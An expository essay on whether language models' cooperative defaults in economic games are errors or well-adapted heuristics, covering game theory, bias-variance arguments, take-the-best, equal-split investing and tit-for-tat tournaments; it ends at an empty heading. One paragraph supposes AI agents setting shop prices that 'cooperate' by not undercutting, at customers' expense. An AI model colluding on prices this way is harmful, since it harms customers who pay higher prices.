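# Cooperative heuristics in AI agents: a flaw to reason away or a good fit to their environment?

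## What are cooperative heuristics, and by what standard could they be rational?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cooperate in simple economic games where each player would earn more by refusing. If the same models reason about the choice first, or if a version built for reasoning plays instead, they often defect, which means they keep what they have and still benefit from what the others give. Researchers disagree about which choice is the error.

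Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had each of four models play fifty rounds of a two-player game against a copy of itself, with a prompt that asked only for the name of an action. Three of the four cooperated in every round, although the prompt named mutual defection as the game's equilibrium, the solution that textbook theory predicts. They count this as "a complete failure to play Nash". In contrast, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models gave less to a common pool than ordinary models did, and they count the reasoning models as the ones that went wrong. So do Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about which game the players are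 in, and arithmetic helps with that part.

### A social dilemma in numbers

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The usual laboratory version is the public goods game. Players keep their money or put it in a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who put in nothing.

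Li and Shirado had their models play a small public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each either contributes all 100 to a shared pool or keeps them. The pool is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends with 200 points. If nobody does, each ends with 100. If three contribute and one doesn't, the pool of 300 becomes 600 and each player receives 150, so the contributors end with 150 and the one who kept their points ends with 250.

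| Other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

In every row, a player earns 50 points more by keeping their 100 points than by contributing them. If contributed, the 100 points become 200 in the pool, of which 50 return to the player and 150 go to the other three. The group as a whole therefore gains 100 points from each player's contribution.

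Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the general formula. A player's payoff is

(*e* − *c*) + *αC*/*N*

where *e* is the starting endowment, *c* the player's own contribution, *C* the sum of all contributions, *α* the multiplier and *N* the number of players. Each point in the pool returns *α*/*N* to the player who put it there. The game is a dilemma when *α* lies between 1 and *N*: above 1, so that contributions enrich the group, and below *N*, so that they cost the contributor. In the four-player game half of each contributed point comes back. In their own experiment, with seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, less than a quarter comes back when all seven share one pool, so the temptation to keep is stronger.

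A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. All four players keeping their points is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 100 points to 50. All four contributing is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 200 to 250. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep, which leaves each player with half of what they would get if all contributed. "Nash" describes the stability of an outcome, and using it to mean "correct" adds a separate claim about how people should play.

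Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the prisoner's dilemma, which is the two-player case. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over fifty rounds, the pairs that always cooperated, and so never played the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection, collected 150 points per player, compared with the 50 they would have collected by playing it every round.

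Repetition changes the problem because a choice in one round can affect what the others do in the next. Suppose the four players meet again and again, and three of them contribute for as long as everyone has contributed so far, then stop for good. If the fourth player keeps, that player gets 250 instead of 200 in that round but 100 instead of 200 in every later round, so a single further round turns the gain into a loss. Contributing is therefore the best reply to such partners, and universal contribution becomes an equilibrium of the repeated game. Universal keeping is still an equilibrium too, since nobody gains by contributing alone among players who never will. But if everybody can foresee the last round, universal contribution is no longer an equilibrium. Players will keep in the last round because there are no later rounds in which the others could respond, which removes the reason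 to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the start.

So requiring agents to play an equilibrium does not mean requiring them to defect. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes this point formally. Agents that learn how their opponents behave, and eventually choose the best reply to it over the whole future, end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be cooperative. Agents that look only one step ahead end up close to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

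Even by the standard of game theory, cooperation in Li and Shirado's basic test is not clearly a mistake. The model chose only once, but the prompt left this out and described future interaction, along with trust and the best strategy, as "uncertain". A player who takes that description literally does not know whether the game is one-shot, in which case keeping is best, or the first round of a repeated game, in which case keeping could lower the player's total payoff.

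### Heuristics, defaults and how a model comes by them

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, and people can follow one without being aware of it (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, *Heuristic decision making*, 2011). Todd and Gigerenzer give an example in *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), which is to bet on a tennis player if theirs is the only name you recognize in the match. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, the pooled name recognition of tennis novices predicted the winner 72% of the time, compared with 69% for experts' ratings. The rule ignores titles, recent form and seedings, but it works because the press writes about winners, which makes their names familiar. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that leaving information out under uncertainty can make a judgment more robust as well as reduce the effort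 it takes.

A cooperative default is an agent's tendency to choose the cooperative action when it answers without step-by-step reasoning. Experimenters can observe this tendency, whereas a heuristic is a rule that might produce it. "Always cooperate", "cooperate first, then copy the other player" and "pick whichever option has the nicer name" would all produce the same quick answer in a single game. A high rate of cooperation in one-shot games is therefore weak evidence of which rule a model follows, if it follows any. The difference matters in a long game with a selfish partner, where these rules would earn very different amounts.

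Not all models cooperate by default. Without explicit reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a similar spread across 25 models, with cooperation rates of 69 to 72% among Anthropic's models and 8 to 57% among Google's. That study collected the models' reasoning along with their choices, so its figures describe their general play more than their quick answers.

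The possible sources of such a tendency depend on how developers make a model. They start with a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Given a passage, a base model continues it in the manner of the people who wrote its training text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example responses, which teaches it to answer questions rather than only continue text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward in further training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a program passes its tests. Developers use RLVR mainly to make reasoning models,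 which work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Li and Shirado suspect that RLHF made these models generous, since human raters reward considerate answers. They attribute the greed to reasoning techniques that they trace partly to programs built to win at poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and none of their experiments isolates a stage of training. Some compare separate models, such as GPT-4o and o1. Others compare one model with and without reasoning, and GPT-4o cooperated less when the prompt made it reason in steps, with no new training. The link to poker seems the weaker half of the explanation, because chain-of-thought reasoning is equally suited to proofs and card games.

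*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) describes how a chain of thought works. The network produces each word in one pass through its layers, then rereads the whole text, including that word, before producing the next. The model can therefore use what it has already written as a notepad. Without that text, it has to answer straight from the question. The difference was clear in the time models took in Li and Shirado's games, where GPT-4o averaged 1.85 seconds and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 25.89.

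Hagendorff and colleagues gave an early OpenAI model, GPT-3-davinci-003, puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The model gave the intuitive wrong answer on 80% of such puzzles. When the researchers told it to use algebra, that figure dropped to 29%, though many of its new answers were wrong in other ways.

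The bat-and-ball puzzle has one correct answer, five cents, for everyone. Whether a player in the social dilemma should keep the 100 points depends on who the other players are, whether they will meet again, and what the player is trying to achieve. Without knowing these things, we can't call quick cooperation a mistake in the way that answering ten cents is.

### Two standards of rationality

In economics the usual standard is consistency. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher Gregory Wheeler sets out one common list of axioms. An agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and the ranking must not run in circles. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse must be exactly as good as the middle one. And if the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, mixing the same third gamble into both, at the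 same odds, must not reverse that. An agent who meets these conditions chooses as if it gave every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, and maximized the expected value

*V* = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome.

The axioms constrain the pattern of an agent's choices but not what it wants, which people who call cooperation "irrational" often overlook. In a single round of the four-player game, a player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 between them. An agent that values another player's point at more than a third of its own will always contribute, and this is fully consistent with the axioms. Calling that choice irrational requires the further assumption that the agent should care only about its own points, which is not among the axioms.

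Inconsistency would be a better charge, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have some evidence for it. They found that larger models cooperated steadily even when the payoffs were rescaled, but this cooperation broke down when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Changing the labels did not change the payoffs, so it should not affect an agent with settled preferences about payoffs.

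Under the rival standard, known as ecological rationality, a rule is rational to the extent that it achieves its user's goals in the environment where it is used. Todd and Gigerenzer take their central image from Herbert Simon, who began the study of bounded rationality, or how agents with limited information and computing power can make good decisions. Simon compared mind and environment to the two blades of scissors, because no one can learn how scissors cut by examining only one blade. The Stanford entry uses birds as an example: where insects crowd the plants and few fly, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that hunts in the air, but the same bird may starve elsewhere.

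*Inquiry under bounds*, on The Brains Blog, points out that when behavior breaks the axioms, one can blame either the agent or the theory. Defenders of ecological rationality often blame the theory. They also decline to call any procedure rational or irrational outright, since the same one can be quick and accurate in one setting and slow and wrong in another. They apply the same standard to explicit optimization, which means listing the options, estimating their consequences and choosing the one with the highest expected payoff. It too has to be judged by how well it works in a given setting.

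On this view, even the dependence on labels might be defensible. If people mostly call an action "cooperating" when cooperation is beneficial, an agent could do well by following the label, with little need to calculate payoffs. It would do badly wherever an opponent chooses the labels. Finding out which situation is more common would require counting cases.

This standard is easy to abuse, because almost any behavior does well in some imaginable environment, and someone defending the behavior can choose that environment. The Stanford entry describes a respectable version of this practice, in which researchers whose analysis of people's goals and environment fails to predict their behavior may revise either one and try again. The same is tempting with a language model, because its environment could mean the human writing it learned from, its training tasks, or the work people now give it.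 The definition specifies the last of these. A default that suited the people who wrote the training text may still suit an AI agent that buys supplies or schedules deliveries, but that can't be assumed.

The two standards also overlap more than their supporters acknowledge. To claim that a heuristic beats a rival, a researcher needs a score that ranks results consistently. Wheeler argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Gigerenzer's school therefore relies on the norms of optimization and consistency that it says it can do without. Under ecological rationality, cooperative defaults still have to be justified, but by their results rather than by whether they satisfy the axioms.

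Some quick answers look bad by either standard. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. Models without explicit reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, which anyone who considers a model's first response wise has to explain.

### Whom does cooperation pay?

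People who call the cooperative default a bug may mean that it is bad for the agent, for the group, or for the people the agent acts for. Even in the small game above, it can be bad for one of these and not for another.

Contributing in a one-shot game always loses the agent 50 points, but in a repeated game it can be an investment. Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version with mixed groups, in which the reasoning model o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

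For the group, the same contribution is a gain of 100. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned more than five times as much as groups made up only of o1. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their game, full cooperation would pay each agent 52 tokens a round and universal free-riding 40. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 39.83, since its partners hardly held back from free-riding either. A defector can thus earn more than the rest of its group but less than a member of a cooperative group. Experimenters who compare players within groups can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from those who compare whole groups.

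Points are of no use to a language model, so they matter only as a stand-in for somebody's interests, and in Li and Shirado's prompts it is unclear whose interests they represent. If four households each send an agent to play the game once, each household loses 50 points through its own agent's generosity and gains from the generosity of the others. If one company runs all four agents, only the total matters, and the company loses 100 points whenever an agent keeps its points. If the four agents instead set prices for competing shops, and "cooperating" means not undercutting each other, cooperation benefits every agent, the group and the shopkeepers, but customers pay higher prices.

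## When does a simple rule beat explicit optimization?

An agent that optimizes in a repeated game has to estimate how its partners will behave, often from only a few rounds of play. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a rule that ignores some of the information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, even when gathering information and computing take no time or effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of heuristics, which is that they save enough time and effort to justify a slightly worse answer. That defense would no longer support a cooperative default once reasoning became quick and easy.

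### Guessing how a new partner will behave

Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics. Suppose someone estimates a quantity from a sample of data. A different sample would have given a different estimate. The bias of the method is the gap between the truth and the average of its estimates over all possible samples. The variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. When the aim is to predict new observations, the expected squared error is

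total error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method, which follows the data closely, tends to have low bias and high variance. A method that ignores most of the data tends to have more bias and less variance, and it predicts better whenever the variance it saves is larger than the squared bias it adds.

Suppose a partner cooperates in each round with probability 0.7, regardless of what happened before. One agent always assumes that partners cooperate 80% of the time. Its guess is off by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01, and it has no variance because it doesn't use data. A second agent watches *n* rounds and uses the share in which the partner cooperated as its estimate. That estimate has no bias, but its variance is 0.7 × 0.3/*n*, or 0.21/*n*. The fixed guess is therefore more accurate on average until the second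 agent has seen 21 rounds. If the partner cooperates only 20% of the time, the fixed guess has a squared error of 0.36, and an estimate from a single round is already more accurate on average.

| Rounds observed | Fixed guess of 0.8, true rate 0.7 | Observed share, true rate 0.7 | Fixed guess of 0.8, true rate 0.2 | Observed share, true rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
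| 5 | 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.36 | 0.032 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.36 | 0.0016 |

These are errors in estimating the partner's rate of cooperation. Predicting the partner's next move also involves noise, which adds 0.21 to the error of both methods when the true rate is 0.7.

The difference can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent only needs to know whether its partner cooperates more often than not. If the true rate is 0.7, an agent that counts three rounds will see at most one cooperation about 22% of the time and wrongly conclude that the partner is mostly selfish. The agent with the fixed guess never makes that mistake. If the true rate is 0.2, the fixed guess is always wrong, while the agent that counts is wrong about 10% of the time.

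This argument can justify guessing that partners will cooperate in games where the best choice depends on what they do. In a one-shot social dilemma, defecting is still the best reply whatever the others do, so even an accurate forecast of their behavior gives no reason to cooperate.

To illustrate, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Curves of higher degree can bend more, so they fitted the sampled days more closely, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted the other days. In an artificial version, where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true shape. The degree-10 curve had bent to fit random variation in its 30 days, which statisticians call overfitting.

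### Take-the-best

The best-studied heuristic of this kind is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It works with cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. The validity of a cue is the number of correct inferences it gives divided by the number of inferences it gives at all, since a cue on which both cities have the same value gives none. The rule has three steps:

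1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that is positive for one city and negative for the other.
3. Choose the city with the positive value.

Suppose the most valid cue is being the national capital and the next is having a soccer team in the top league. If neither city is the capital, the user checks which has a team. If only one does, the user picks that city and ignores universities, industries and airports, even if all of those cues favor the other city.

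Simple rules are usually compared with multiple regression, which gives every cue the weight that best fits the known cases and adds up the results. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers used one part of each dataset to set up the methods and the rest to test them. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on the new ones, as was tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each option without weighting them. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to predict the result, experienced ones expected take-the-best to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression, and nobody expected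 it to be more accurate.

Regression is an old method, so a fair test needs stronger competitors. In 2003, Chater and colleagues used the city task to compare take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training examples made up no more than 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they made up more. Brighton later pointed out that this test also scored the methods on their training examples, which rewards memorizing. In Brighton's tests, which used only new cases, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

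The simplification that helped take-the-best was ranking each cue on its own, ignoring how the cues relate to one another. A more careful version ranks each further cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. On the city task, this change lowered accuracy to about the level of the decision trees. In an artificial environment where Gigerenzer and Brighton could measure bias and variance separately, nearly all of the gap between the two versions came from variance. Ignoring how cues relate does not always help, though, because in a second artificial environment the careful version won, this time through lower variance.

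### Dividing money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how an investor should divide money among assets, given each asset's expected return, its risk, and how the returns move together. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that he split his own retirement savings equally. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared an equal split with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to cope with poor estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split.

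Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, shows how a small estimation error can distort Markowitz's formula for dividing money among assets. In its example, two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and the same risk, and they move almost in step, so the best division is half and half. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula recommends putting 635% of the money into the first asset and minus 535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. An error of one percentage point leads to this enormous bet because the formula doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimates. For values typical of the US stock market, *1/N* calculates that Markowitz's method needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets. Investors normally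 use five or ten years of data.

*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. One of its three measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. The table compares an equal split with two versions of Markowitz's method, one given the returns for the whole period in advance and one limited to estimates from the previous ten years, as an investor would be.

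| Assets | Equal split | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz from past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.219 | 0.486 | 0.140 |
| US industries | 0.221 | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| Country indexes | 0.092 | 0.273 | 0.044 |
| Three broad US portfolios | 0.152 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.189 | 0.479 | 0.263 |
| The same, with three further portfolios | 0.194 | 0.695 | 0.422 |

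Optimization always beats the equal split with hindsight, but it loses in four of the six sets when it uses only past data. Only the loss among industries is large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. Optimization clearly wins in the last set, with more than twice the ratio of the equal split. But even there, the certain return that an investor would accept in exchange for the optimized portfolio is less than half that for the equal split. Gelmini and Uberti found more strategies that sometimes beat the equal split than the original study had, but none of the strategies they tried did so everywhere.

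The equal split owes this record to being close to optimal as well as to its low variance. Low variance alone isn't enough, since putting all the money into the first asset in the alphabet also has no variance. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that if one common factor drives all returns, and the remaining risks cancel out across assets, an equal split approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of assets grows. They also show that when there are few assets relative to the months of data, a mixture of the equal split and an estimated portfolio does better than the equal split alone.

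### Conditions that favor simple rules

The evidence that simple rules can beat explicit optimization is strongest when data is scarce. Variance shrinks as observations accumulate but bias doesn't, so a flexible method will usually overtake a rigid one once it has enough data. Noise has a similar effect to scarcity because each observation carries less information. In early work, tallying did well against regression when the cues jointly explained roughly half or less of the variation in the outcome and there were no more than about ten cases per cue. An agent dealing with a stranger has no cases at all, so it has to start from a guess.

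Unstable surroundings also make data scarce, because old observations stop being relevant. Suppose the partner in the example cooperates 70% of the time for ten rounds and 20% of the time after that. After twenty rounds, estimating the new rate by the share of all rounds in which it cooperated gives an expected squared error of about 0.07. Using only the last five rounds gives an error of 0.032 from a quarter of the data. The fixed guess of 0.8 has an error of 0.36, so instability favors rules that discard old information over rules that never take in any.

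*Human Heuristics for Autonomous Agents* (Bagnoli, Guazzini and Liò, 2008) shows the same thing in a simulation of many agents. The agents passed on messages, some of them corrupted, and could either trust a sender or spend resources checking the message against a central database. Each agent kept a record of how reliable every partner had been and a single figure for how common corruption was overall. Agents could use the individual records to isolate bad senders efficiently when these stayed the same, but the records were useless when the bad senders changed at every step. In that case, only the overall figure helped to contain the corruption.

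Take-the-best also gains when one cue dominates. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. The later cues can then never overturn the first one that separates the options, so take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum, and checking the extra cues is wasted effort. Strong overlap between cues also helps, because later cues mostly repeat the first. But take-the-best can still lose when a cue dominates. It lost to its more careful version in the artificial environment where each cue outweighed the later ones. Take-the-best had no bias there, but the more careful version had less variance.

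The case for simple rules is different when nobody can list the possible outcomes. Leaving an outcome out of an expected-payoff calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. *Embodied Heuristics* traces this concern to Herbert Simon, who wanted to study decisions outside "small worlds", meaning situations of calculable risk such as a lottery. An agent deciding whether to break an agreement may include this month's gain and the partner's likely response, but miss the customer who hears about it a year later. An agent can follow a rule such as "keep agreements" without listing the outcomes. This argument is weaker than the one from variance, because without a list of outcomes it is also hard to show that the rule does well, so support for the rule has to come from its track record.

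Gigerenzer and Brighton include a result from game theory among their cases of less being more. Two players who use tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, can earn more in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma than two who reason backward from the last round and defect. The result holds, but lower variance doesn't explain it, because the backward reasoners predict each other perfectly. They earn less because each one's defection lowers the other's payoff.

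### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics often beat regression but reject the usual explanation. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and revises it as data arrive. The stronger the prior, the less a given amount of data changes it. Parpart and colleagues proved that Bayesian inference reduces to tallying or take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong.

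The proof for tallying builds on ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues to minimize

(squared error on the known cases) + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights)

With *θ* at zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising *θ* pulls the weights toward zero, which is equivalent to holding a stronger prior belief that they are small. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the reasoner already knows the direction of each cue, for example that a higher league position never makes a soccer team less likely to win. As the prior strengthens, the weights shrink and become equal to one another. Only relative weights matter when comparing two options, so the method becomes tallying, which counts cues. A second model penalizes attention to the correlations between cues, and with an infinite penalty and a suitable decision rule it becomes take-the-best.

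In both models, a range of intermediate methods lies between ordinary regression and the heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested these on the 20 datasets that had made take-the-best famous, and an intermediate method performed best on all 20. In the first model, this was true whether it learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. When the direction of every cue was supplied in advance, even ordinary regression beat tallying, which suggests that some of regression's earlier losses came from getting directions wrong. They also found a dataset of house prices in which take-the-best beat regression with 20 training comparisons but lost with 100. They conclude that the best method always uses all the information and gives it the right weight.

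The partner example shows both the strength of this objection and its limit. A third agent could treat its guess of 0.8 as if it were 21 rounds of earlier experience and average it with what it sees. If the true rate is 0.7, its squared error after 21 real rounds is 0.005, half that of the fixed guess or simple counting. After five rounds it is 0.008, compared with 0.01 for the fixed guess and 0.042 for counting. But 21 is the best weight only because it is calculated from the true rate, which the agent doesn't know. With a partner who cooperates 20% of the time, the same mixture has an error of 0.24 after five rounds, about seven times that of counting.

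A defender of heuristics can therefore reply that someone has to choose the strength of the prior, which takes either data or luck. Parpart and colleagues allow that intermediate methods may require too much computation for a brain, and that heuristics could then be a practical approximation. This reply is stronger for take-the-best than for a fixed belief about a partner, where the mixture takes one line of arithmetic. The mixture also recovers from a bad start. After a thousand rounds with the uncooperative partner, its error is 0.0003, while the fixed guess's error is still 0.36. This favors a cooperative default that starts with trust and revises it, rather than one that trusts regardless of what happens.

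### How would anyone find the right rule?

All these results concern a rule that researchers have already matched to a task. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) ask how an agent could acquire such a rule. Gigerenzer's school holds that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics fitted to their surroundings by evolution, development and learning. The school often criticizes classical rationality for requiring impossible amounts of computation. Otworowska and colleagues argue that adaptation has the same problem, because finding a set of heuristics that fits the environment can require impossible amounts of computation even if each heuristic is easy to use.

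Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate the proof and extend it. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with its own set of events present and actions that would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a short chain of checks, each of which gives an action to take if a particular event is present and otherwise leads to the next check. A toolbox is a set of these chains plus a similar chain for choosing among them, and its score is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. For ten actions and forty events, they count about 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than there are elementary particles in the universe.

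Some problems have shortcuts that make them easy to solve even when there are a huge number of candidates, but Rich and colleagues prove that this one is NP-hard. A method that reliably solved it in reasonable time would also solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A search that takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, would need about 36 million years at a thousand steps a second when *n* is 60.

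The problem stays hard even if the toolbox only has to succeed in a small fixed share of situations, there are only two actions, the toolbox contains a single heuristic, or a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. It also stays hard if the environment changes one element at a time, because a small change can require rebuilding the whole toolbox. Gradual improvement can then get stuck far below an acceptable score.

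Defenders of heuristics point out that people and animals use some of them successfully, as when a fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Rich and colleagues respond that researchers chose those tasks and environments, so the examples show that good matches exist but not that adaptation tends to find them. A better answer is that the proof covers every logically possible environment, and real ones may have some structure that makes the search manageable. Rich and colleagues agree, calling the toolbox theory incomplete rather than false, and want its supporters to say what that structure is.

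Bayesian inference is also intractable in general, so the difficulty gives the other side no advantage. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues examine the same challenge for two further theories of how minds manage with limited resources in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020). Iris van Rooij, who worked on all three papers, says in *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017) that the heuristics camp has lost its lead and that it is still unclear which theory is best.

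The proof does not affect results such as the one on equal division, which compare particular rules on particular data. It does weaken the inference that a habit must suit its environment because a long process of selection or learning produced it. This applies to the cooperative defaults of both humans and language models. But checking a rule is much easier than finding one. Given a list of situations and the satisfactory actions in each, anyone can count how often the rule succeeds. For cooperation, the hard part is drawing up a list that resembles the situations the agent will meet.

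## Which simple rules do well in repeated and uncertain games?

For a cooperative rule, such a list has to cover how likely the players are to meet again, how often a move goes wrong, and which rules the other players follow. Researchers have varied all of these in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, usually with the same payoffs that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave their language models. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

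### How likely does another round have to be?

Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, the continuation probability. A player's partner uses the grim rule, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. A player who cheats this partner gets 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The gain is 2 points once, and the loss is 2 points in each later round, of which there will be δ/(1 − δ) on average. The loss is at least as large as the gain when

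δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

So the threat works if δ, the chance of another meeting, is at least 0.5. No threat is harsher than permanent defection, so nothing can make constant cooperation stable below 0.5. Milder rules need a higher δ. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player can cheat it once, cooperate during the one round of retaliation, and return to mutual cooperation in the round after that. The cheater gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3.

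The folk theorem is a general result of this kind. Roughly, if another round is likely enough, any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than they would from mutual defection. Players can therefore cooperate in every round or take turns exploiting each other. Taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round and, with these payoffs, can be stable at a continuation probability as low as 0.25. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any probability. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) points out that the folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen.

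What a player should do depends on what they expect of the partner. Suppose the partner uses either tit-for-tat or constant defection, and the player has to choose between the same two rules. Comparing the expected totals, tit-for-tat is the better choice if the chance that the partner uses it too is at least

(1 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

With δ at 0.6, the partner must be at least 50% likely to use tit-for-tat for cooperation to be worthwhile. The threshold falls to 20% with δ at 0.75 and to about 6% at 0.9. An agent that expects a long game therefore doesn't need a good estimate of how trustworthy its partner is, because it can find out by risking one bad round. In experiments without errors, whether cooperation is worthwhile with a partner who is 50% likely to use tit-for-tat has been a good guide to when people cooperate.

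### Tit-for-tat and its tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments around 1980 to find out how best to play the repeated game. Contestants submitted programs, and each program played all the others, as well as a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments by earning the highest average score.

It did so without ever outscoring a partner. A player who defects only in reply to a defection can at best draw level, and finishes behind anyone who defects to the end. These are the points that each rule collects over ten rounds:

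| Rule | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

In a tournament with two tit-for-tat players and one constant defector, where each also plays a copy of itself, tit-for-tat averages 23 points a match and the defector averages 12.7. The defector still wins both of its matches against tit-for-tat. If a player who always cooperates replaces one of the tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat still averages 23, but the defector averages 24.7 and wins the tournament. The defector's extra points all come from its match against the unconditional cooperator.

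A tournament victory depends on who else has entered. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed Axelrod's first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and concluded that tit-for-tat's success also depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoff values. The twentieth-anniversary tournament, held in 2004, was an extreme case of other entrants affecting the result. A team from Southampton University submitted 60 of the 233 entries, according to *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). The team's entries recognized one another through their moves and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top three places.

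### What happens when moves go wrong

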